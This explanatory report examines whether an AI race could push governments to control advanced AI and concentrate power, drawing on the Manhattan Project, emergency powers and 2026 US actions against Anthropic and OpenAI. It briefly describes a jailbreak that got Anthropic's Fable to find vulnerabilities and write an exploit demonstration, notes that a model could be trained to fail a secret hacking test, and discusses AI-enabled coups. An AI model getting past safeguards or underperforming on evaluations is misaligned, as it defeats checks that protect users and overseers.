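# Government Control and Concentration of Power in Advanced AI, and the Institutions That Might Check Them

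## What is the argument that an AI race could concentrate power in governments?

Private companies, most of them in the United States and China, build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers argue that governments which see AI as the key to military and economic dominance will take charge of it. They warn that the few people who then direct the systems could hold power that no court, legislature or electorate can check. Others worry more about companies that become more powerful than governments, or about governments too weak to restrain a dangerous technology. The dispute raises the old problem of how to give a state enough power to protect people without leaving them defenseless against it.

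Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Such a system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software. Definitions vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets a stricter standard, requiring AI to match the best human at every cognitive job. People who disagree about whether AGI is near may therefore be using different definitions. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum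 and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run it. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. Training and running large models also require compute, meaning chips and data centers. A government that wants control can guard a data center, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

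An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up development because it fears another will get there first. Similarly, two shops might each open on Sundays only because they expect the other to. States in a race most fear a rival gaining a decisive military advantage, which is a lead large enough to defeat or coerce everyone else, including nuclear powers. Power concentration is a shift of power to so few people that others can no longer check or replace them. For example, a ruler who controls the vote count can't be voted out, unlike a powerful prime minister with a huge majority.

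### The argument in six steps

1. A race between states raises the perceived stakes of AI.
2. Governments respond by taking control of its development.
3. Secrecy, which the race seems to demand, weakens outside checks.
4. AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation now limits what rulers can do.
5. Power concentrates in the few people who direct the AI, and it may stay there.
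6. Shared institutions could reduce the danger, by slowing the race or by dividing control.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) come closest to making the whole case in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that an American victory in a race to superintelligence would probably undermine the liberal democracy that its advocates want to defend. The AI Futures Project essay explains the reasoning about secrecy. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, explains how automation could free rulers from their dependence on other people. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research group Forethought, tentatively argues against merging Western efforts because of the power that a single project would hold. Rendall and colleagues give the most recent account of the race, though they worry more about war and losing control of AI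 than about tyranny at home.

The first step in the argument requires only that a government believe a rival could gain a decisive advantage from AI, because a mistaken belief gives it the same motive to act as a correct one. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach AGI first, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. President Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But leaders who are unconvinced that AI would bring such an advantage lack this motive, and they have some grounds for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to build it.

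Alarm about AI does not have to end in a government takeover, and can lead to something close to the opposite. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on September 29, 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

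Hadshar imagines a scenario in which events go the other way. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, Chinese competitors follow within months, and the US government puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and provides the council's security systems and AI advisors. By 2035 Apex's executives are strong enough to seize the council outright, but they don't need to because they already steer its decisions through their software. The scenario shows that the phrase "government control" is ambiguous, since the government takes over the AI industry but company executives end up directing government decisions. It is not evidence that anything like this will happen.

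Secrecy can keep a project hidden from domestic overseers without hiding it from foreign rivals. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. AI Futures Project expects this pattern to recur with AI. It guessed that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears, and that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen that gap. A few dozen people would then judge whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and a similar number of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to heed. Company leaders would have a reason to tell the president early. A president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knows about it will see the whistleblower as a traitor.

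The essay concedes that concealment could be impossible if training depended on millions of customer interactions, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide the necessary data centers from China. But an overseer who knows that a project exists still needs to know what its systems can do and who gives them orders.

Rulers have always needed other people. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon employs 1.5 million, to show that anyone with a large undertaking has had to persuade a large workforce that it is at least acceptable. Workers can strike, clerks can leak and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but AI systems in the same jobs might do none of this. A government that depends on taxes from working people also has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and content, and it loses that reason if AI companies provide most of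 its revenue. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI in place of human supporters, but a government could stop heeding its voters without a coup. This part of the argument requires AI systems that can replace an army or a civil service, and institutions willing to install them, whereas the fear and secrecy in the earlier parts can arise from a forecast alone.

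Concentrated power also does not always last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration alone establishes neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts them has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Hadshar's explanation is a set of feedback loops in which control of institutions brings wealth and command over information, wealth buys political influence, and people who cannot tell what is happening cannot organize against it. Speed could make correction harder still. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a rapid loop, could severely erode checks on power, although the spread of the technology to other parties could help to preserve them. *Reframing AI Loss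 of Control* (2026) points out that a government can gain control at the people's expense, but that several parties can also lose control at the same time. A state that seized AI it could not manage would lose control along with its citizens.

The remedy in the sixth step depends on rivals wanting it. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Verification, meaning ways to check that a party is keeping to an agreement, can give each side confidence that the other is holding back. Multilateral oversight goes further by having several states supervise AI development under shared rules, somewhat as international inspectors visit nuclear plants.

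Other proposals work within a country as well as between countries. One is distributed access, which lets many independent parties use advanced AI. Another is a transparency requirement, a legal duty to disclose capabilities, risks, incidents, decisions or uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse favor spreading data centers across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Any of these remedies could fail. Rivals may refuse to sign an agreement, and a shared body in charge of the world's most powerful AI would itself concentrate power.

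Each step can fail separately, and the prediction of lasting, unchecked rule needs all of the first five. Suppose each step had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it. The chance that all five hold would then be about 17%, or one in six. The 70% figure is made up, but it illustrates how someone can find every step likely and the conclusion unlikely. A one-in-six chance would still justify a good deal of precaution. Power could also concentrate even if one of the steps failed, because it could happen without a race, or without a government takeover.

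### The main opposing views

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, fears the opposite, that governments will lose the ability to restrain AI development as hardware spreads and algorithms improve. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, focuses on the leading AI company, which could pull far ahead in an intelligence explosion even though the top developers are now within months of one another. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project could in effect become a world government, that is a reason to want governments rather than a company to lead it, provided that several democracies share it and the arrangement is temporary.

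Another objection is that winning the race may not give a government decisive power over the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over many human tasks without giving any one actor the means to defeat all the others. Even if they are right, governments may still race for such an advantage.

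Barnett's and Cotra's worries do not refute the six steps, but they make the remedy harder to design, because a government too weak to abuse AI may also be too weak to restrain a company that abuses it.

### Degrees of government control

Government control is state power over who builds, releases or uses advanced AI, and it comes in degrees. The lightest form is disclosure rules, which require developers to report what their models can do and what has gone wrong but leave every decision to the developers. Under mandatory testing, officials or their contractors also examine the models. Release approval goes further by letting the government block a release. A statute may grant that power explicitly, as drug laws do. In de facto licensing, developers need official approval in practice, though no law requires it.

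Under compelled service, officials order a developer to supply a model or adapt it to their purposes, as wartime governments have ordered factories to make munitions. Part ownership gives the state a share of the profits and perhaps a vote. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a report of talks about a much smaller stake in OpenAI. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls such stakes "soft" nationalization and outright ownership "hard" nationalization. It rejects both, mainly because, it argues, political decisions would displace competition and experiment. The most extreme form of control is a centralized project, in which a single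 national effort replaces competing developers of the most advanced AI.

This order goes from the state making rules to the state running the technology, which only roughly matches how much power the state has. A government with a 5 percent stake in a company may have less say over a model than an agency that can block its release. But even a small stake changes the government's motives, because it then profits from a company it must also regulate.

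### Four tests for excessive control

Aviation regulators can ground aircraft, and few people consider that tyrannical. Four features make this kind of power tolerable, and their absence is a sign that control of AI has gone beyond ordinary regulation. First, a legislature granted the power by law and can withdraw it. Second, the rules are public, so developers know in advance what they must do, and outsiders can see whether officials treat a critic's company worse than a friend's. Third, someone independent of the controller, usually a court, can review and reverse decisions. Fourth, the law limits what the controller may do with the AI.

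The limit on use has no close parallel in aviation. An agency gains nothing by grounding an airliner, but if it withholds a powerful model from everyone else and keeps using it, it gains an advantage over everyone it regulates. It could use the model against leakers, journalists or the opposition's computers, and the people best placed to object would have no comparable tool to help them find out.

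A government can fail these tests at any degree of control. A testing scheme that rests on phone calls and unwritten threats could fail all four, while a centralized project with a statute, published rules, judicial review and tight limits on use could pass, at least on paper. Forethought doubts that such formal safeguards would be enough. It argues that competition forces rival developers to sell access to their systems to survive, whereas a single project's safeguards would depend on policy and so be easier to undo. The group had seen no plan that explained what would stop such a project from ignoring its safeguards once it had huge power.

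## Why would a race push governments to take control?

Suppose officials come to believe that AI will decide who wins the next war. To them, a company that owns the best model then looks like a private firm with its own missiles. The model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and a spy who copied them and had enough chips to run the model would have a working weapon. So officials vet the staff, guard the buildings and restrict what researchers may publish. The company complains about the cost of these measures, and the government starts to pay because it demanded them. The government can end up directing the work even though nobody voted for a takeover.

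A rival makes it harder for governments to resist taking control. Without one, a legislature could spend two years writing rules. Officials who think a lead of a few months could decide a war would not wait that long, and anything they told the public would also reach the rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in AI, wrote the best-known version of this argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thinks no private company could keep out Chinese spies once stealing model weights became their top priority. Keeping them out would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for the data centers, some of which only a government can supply. He considers this almost reason enough for a government project. But Lockheed Martin keeps military secrets and remains a private company, so the danger of theft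 is a better argument for strict security rules than for government ownership. Forethought argues that the government could provide or require strong security at several labs, and that a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks.

Aschenbrenner also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow. He imagines officials who must decide at once whether to delay training by three months, given ambiguous safety measurements and a report that China has stolen the weights. He admits that a government might decide badly, but he trusts a startup even less.

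His argument about command supports more government control than his others, because guarding and funding a lab would not change who gives the AI its orders. He compares leaving superintelligence to a chief executive with giving Elon Musk the final say over the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for a very long time, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. The nuclear arsenal is an odd model for restraint, though, because an American president can order a launch alone, while some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide, as Gibbons points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). Generals also could not refuse an illegal order that bypassed them.

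### A government project by 2028?

Aschenbrenner expected startling advances in 2025 or 2026, then a frightening demonstration, such as a model that hacked critical systems on its own. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington would turn somber. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence would follow by 2030. He thought the project might be a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, with ties to the Pentagon like Boeing's, and would not have to involve literal nationalization.

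Some of this had happened by December 2026. President Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal AI task force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew.

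Even the trigger was close to the one Aschenbrenner described. According to VandeHei, at least three companies told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If VandeHei is right, the episode is a small example of the mechanism, in which officials saw a private discovery as a potential weapon and worried about theft.

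But the labs have not merged. VandeHei describes separate companies that still handle their own security and police themselves, and private investment still pays for most of the build-out. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

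So Aschenbrenner was right about which officials would get involved and roughly when, but so far wrong about the form their involvement would take. The period his prediction covers runs until the end of 2028. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), also quoted his warning that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. That deadline has passed, but it is hard to tell whether he was right because successful espionage usually goes undetected.

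### The Commission's proposal

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission officially called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve, listed the project first among ten key recommendations. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked Congress to have the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of all lower-rated orders at private suppliers.

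Despite the name, the recommendation did not call for state ownership. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He noted that the Manhattan Project also ran on contracts with industry. But the government owned the plutonium reactors that the chemical company DuPont built for that project at Hanford, in Washington State, so working through contracts does not rule out state ownership.

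The DX rating could be the stronger measure, because advanced chips are scarce and a program with priority access to them might leave few for anyone else. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that a government project that monopolized compute could in effect ban private frontier training without nationalizing any company.

Kuiken said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had. His case for urgency therefore did not depend on evidence that China was ahead. This assumption is almost impossible to refute, and it would support the same program even if Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that China is racing.

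### What happened with the atomic bomb

Gibbons thinks nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison for AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

Aschenbrenner writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, which is nearly right. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few House leaders in February 1944 and a few senators that June, because he needed their help to keep the project funded. The rest of Congress approved most of the project's roughly $2 billion without knowing what it was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, started asking about the plant at Hanford. Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. Truman became vice president in January 1945 and got his first full briefing on the bomb nearly two weeks after he became president that April.

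Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who resigned for that reason.

After the war Congress wrote government control of atomic energy into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also made the government the sole owner of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Unlike ordinary classified information, information about making atomic weapons or producing fissionable material was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, until the Commission decided otherwise. Someone who passed it on in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Even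 Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, lost access to this information. That same summer, American diplomats were proposing to put atomic energy under an international authority through the Baruch Plan.

In 1954, Congress partly reopened the field by letting private companies build and own reactors under license, though the government owned the nuclear fuel until 1964. The government has kept its monopoly on the weapons, and atomic information is still classified from the moment it is created.

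The atomic case fits the first half of the argument well, since a race led to a state project and the project led to secrecy that outlasted the race. It gives much less support to the idea that state control leads to unchecked rule. The 1946 act was a public law, and it set up a joint committee of Congress that the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep informed. This allowed far more scrutiny than the wartime project had. The United States also continued to hold elections during the four years when it was the only country with the most destructive weapon in the world.

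AI also differs from atomic energy in that companies already own it and sell it to many customers. Nobody was selling atomic energy in 1942, so the state had no owners to displace or customers to disappoint. Aschenbrenner concedes that even his government project would give the private sector a larger role than is usual for weapons of mass destruction.

### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

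Aschenbrenner expects companies to return to civilian products once the initial danger has passed. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave reasons to doubt this kind of expectation in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He described a ratchet effect, in which government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterward, but not to where it would have been without the crisis. Agencies and firms that gained from the new powers defend them, court rulings that upheld them remain as precedents, and the public gets used to them. Higgs was more interested in a government's authority than in its spending.

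Wartime powers in the United States have sometimes outlasted the wars that prompted them. The federal government took over the railroads in 1917 and returned them in 1920, but with tighter regulation than before the war. Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law against trading with the enemy. The priority system behind the DX rating rests on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to deal with shortages of materials such as steel and aluminum during the Korean War, and has renewed dozens of times. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the same act to make developers of large AI models report their safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes his order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI.

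That order is also evidence against Higgs, because Trump revoked it in January 2025, after less than 15 months. Other government powers have also shrunk or ended. Federal spending fell from more than 40 percent of the economy in 1944 to about 11 percent in 1948, slightly above its level in 1940, and most price controls and rationing had ended by then. The R Street Institute cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and prices, as an example of industries capturing their regulators. But Congress abolished the board, so even entrenched controls can end, though these lasted about 40 years. Aschenbrenner's favorite comparison for sudden government action is the response to Covid in March 2020, and few of those restrictions remain.

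Like the examples, the theory has problems. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest public sectors, so states can grow a lot without fighting a war. Higgs also compares what happened with what would have happened without the crisis, which nobody can observe.

Governments seem to keep the legal authority they gain in emergencies more often than they keep day-to-day control. Railroad owners, for example, got their trains back after wartime control. This is somewhat reassuring about AI, but wars usually end on a clear date, and a race to superintelligence may not. The officials who held the emergency powers would themselves judge whether the danger had passed.

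### Is a state project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner says a race would push governments to take control in some form. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the broader claim that governments have taken authority over every technology that had both civilian and military uses and significantly changed the power of states. But the claim covers only "national security applications", which makes it much weaker. Governments also control the military uses of computers and trucks, and they haven't nationalized either industry. One of the paper's own examples is the telephone network, which American companies built and owned. The government later regulated it and required it to provide access for national security.

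Electricity is perhaps the best counterexample. Every arms factory depends on it, yet no government needed a secret national electricity project to keep its military advantages. The state guards the last few steps, where engineers turn ordinary industrial inputs into a bomber, and buys the rest. Whether AI can work this way depends on how much work it takes to turn a model into a weapon. If a model needs secret data and specialized tools before an army can use it, the government can protect those and leave the model on the market. But a model that can find a flaw in an enemy's codes on request would itself need guarding. The encryption findings of 2026 make that possibility harder to dismiss.

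Forethought disputes the economic version of the inevitability claim, which is that training will become so expensive that only one project can afford it. It argues that if the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also discourages a monopoly. Forethought does expect heavy government involvement for national security reasons, but says that contracts and partnerships would serve that purpose without a merger.

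A government that wants to win the race also has a reason not to take control. Control could stifle the experimentation that the R Street Institute wants to protect, and Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Aschenbrenner himself, who recounts that the early American committee on uranium gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for research and later spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was coming.

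In early 2025 the rivalry with China was already intense, but it was an argument for leaving AI companies alone. That February, Axios described a Washington that was eager to outcompete China and intended to regulate AI very little. By late 2026 the models could do much more, and the R Street Institute observes that talk of nationalization revived after Anthropic called its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. This suggests that a race alone can push a government either way, and that officials seek control when they see a capability they would not want an enemy to have. A year and a half of American politics is weak evidence for a general rule, but it fits the atomic case, in which officials moved slowly until they believed that a bomb would work.

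### Steering without owning

Governments have many ways to get what they want from companies without owning them. According to the R Street Institute, the Trump administration acquired stakes or special "golden shares" in a dozen companies within a year, and used one to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Some AI executives would welcome some public control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is uneasy about private companies building AI and suggests joint governance, as Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*.

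Informal steering avoids part of the danger of putting a single project under one chain of command. The companies remain rivals with separate staffs, and each can refuse a request. VandeHei could not establish that all of them had paused their encryption research. VandeHei approves of the cooperation between the government and the labs, and says the NSA has a role because no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the top models.

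Outsiders cannot see how the government steers AI companies. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without explaining why it keeps this quiet. The task force is more open about its existence but not much clearer about its rules. In October, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, in the same week as a meeting that discussed no new rules. Companies therefore have to guess what officials want, and they have good reason to do more than officials may require.

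The NSA also has its own interest in the companies' findings, since breaking codes is a large part of its work, and VandeHei mentions no limit on what it can do with them. It may be using them only to repair American systems, and the public warning it issued in early December is some evidence of that.

The basic facts are in dispute, including whether the NSA asked for a pause. A formal order would have left a document that a judge or a congressional committee could demand to see, and Congress could have repealed the order.

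## How much control have governments already taken?

By December 2026, the United States government could in practice delay the release of the most capable American models, though Congress had passed no law for that purpose and officials denied that anyone needed their permission. China had required companies to register public chatbots since 2023. It published those rules, but it also pressured companies and their staff in ways that outsiders could only partly see. Neither government had merged its AI developers into a centralized project.

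### An order that disclaims licensing

The American controls began with worry about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company let only selected partners use it. Such a model can help a hospital find and patch flaws in its systems, but it can also help a criminal break in. The next month Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had offered theirs for testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

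On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has the NSA director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

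Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left as White House AI czar in March, reportedly dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

The order does not "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials later made this disclaimer sound broader than it is. It covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves federal agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no right to sue if officials ignore it. The Commerce Department used one of those other laws ten days after Trump signed the order.

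### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two new models on June 9, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners who defend computer systems. They are the same model underneath, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a trick for getting past such safeguards.

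On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that the models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies had contacted officials by the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed on June 12. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. A formal letter arrived at about 5:20 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

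In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before it let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. He did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Administration officials also believed that the jailbreak gave Fable's users the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If they were right, anyone with a Fable account could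 have had a tool that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release.

They also said they had tried gentler methods first, and one official said they had been left with no choice. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

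Anthropic disputes most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. People close to the company also say that it had the government's approval to release Fable, never refused to fix anything, and had cut off the foreign organization without needing a threat.

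Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the most specific evidence either side has published. If it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has published no evidence that would let outsiders check its more alarming claim. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls.

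Officials had to decide before most of this evidence existed. On June 12 they knew that a large and credible company believed the safeguards had failed. A pause would delay Anthropic's customers somewhat, while a successful attack on a bank or power grid could be much harder to undo. This difference could justify a short suspension even if the evidence later turned out to be weak. It is a weaker justification for keeping Fable offline for 19 days, although Anthropic spent part of that time training a new classifier.

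The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department often sends companies private "is-informed" letters telling them they need a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

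On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 he lifted all the controls. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

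Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for government tests. Lutnick reserved the right to require a license again if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. This fits Higgs's ratchet fairly well, because the ban ended but the government kept some of the influence it had gained.

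### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), supports that description. It reports that the model performed about as well as an early version of Mythos on a test of exploiting software flaws. However, in OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

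OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26. According to Quartz (2026), about 20 partners were to get access, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving it "customer by customer". Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval from government agencies (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*). OpenAI accepted the delay but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

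After more testing by CAISI, the company announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on GPT-5.6 described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

### Choosing the first users

Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide who could try their most powerful models early. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had started to make that choice. One said that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners involved in future rollouts. Another source said that Gold Eagle, a new government program to find and fix software flaws, would put the White House in charge of which companies got new models. The White House again replied that everything was voluntary.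 ChinaTechNews reposted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

These sources are anonymous, but the report is believable because officials had already approved early users of both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Their choices can matter a lot, since a bank that gets a model a month early can fix its software before criminals have a similar tool. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical president who gives early access to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if the list of partners is secret, the party that was left out might never find out.

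The administration finished the framework for these reviews by early August and then declined to publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to people briefed on the contents, the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The models must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

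The government has good reason to keep the hacking test secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them. The order classified the test for the government's use but did not classify the framework, which sets out procedures. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Keeping the procedures private may defeat their purpose. Semafor reports worries in the industry that companies without a briefing will not volunteer, because they do not know what they would be agreeing to.

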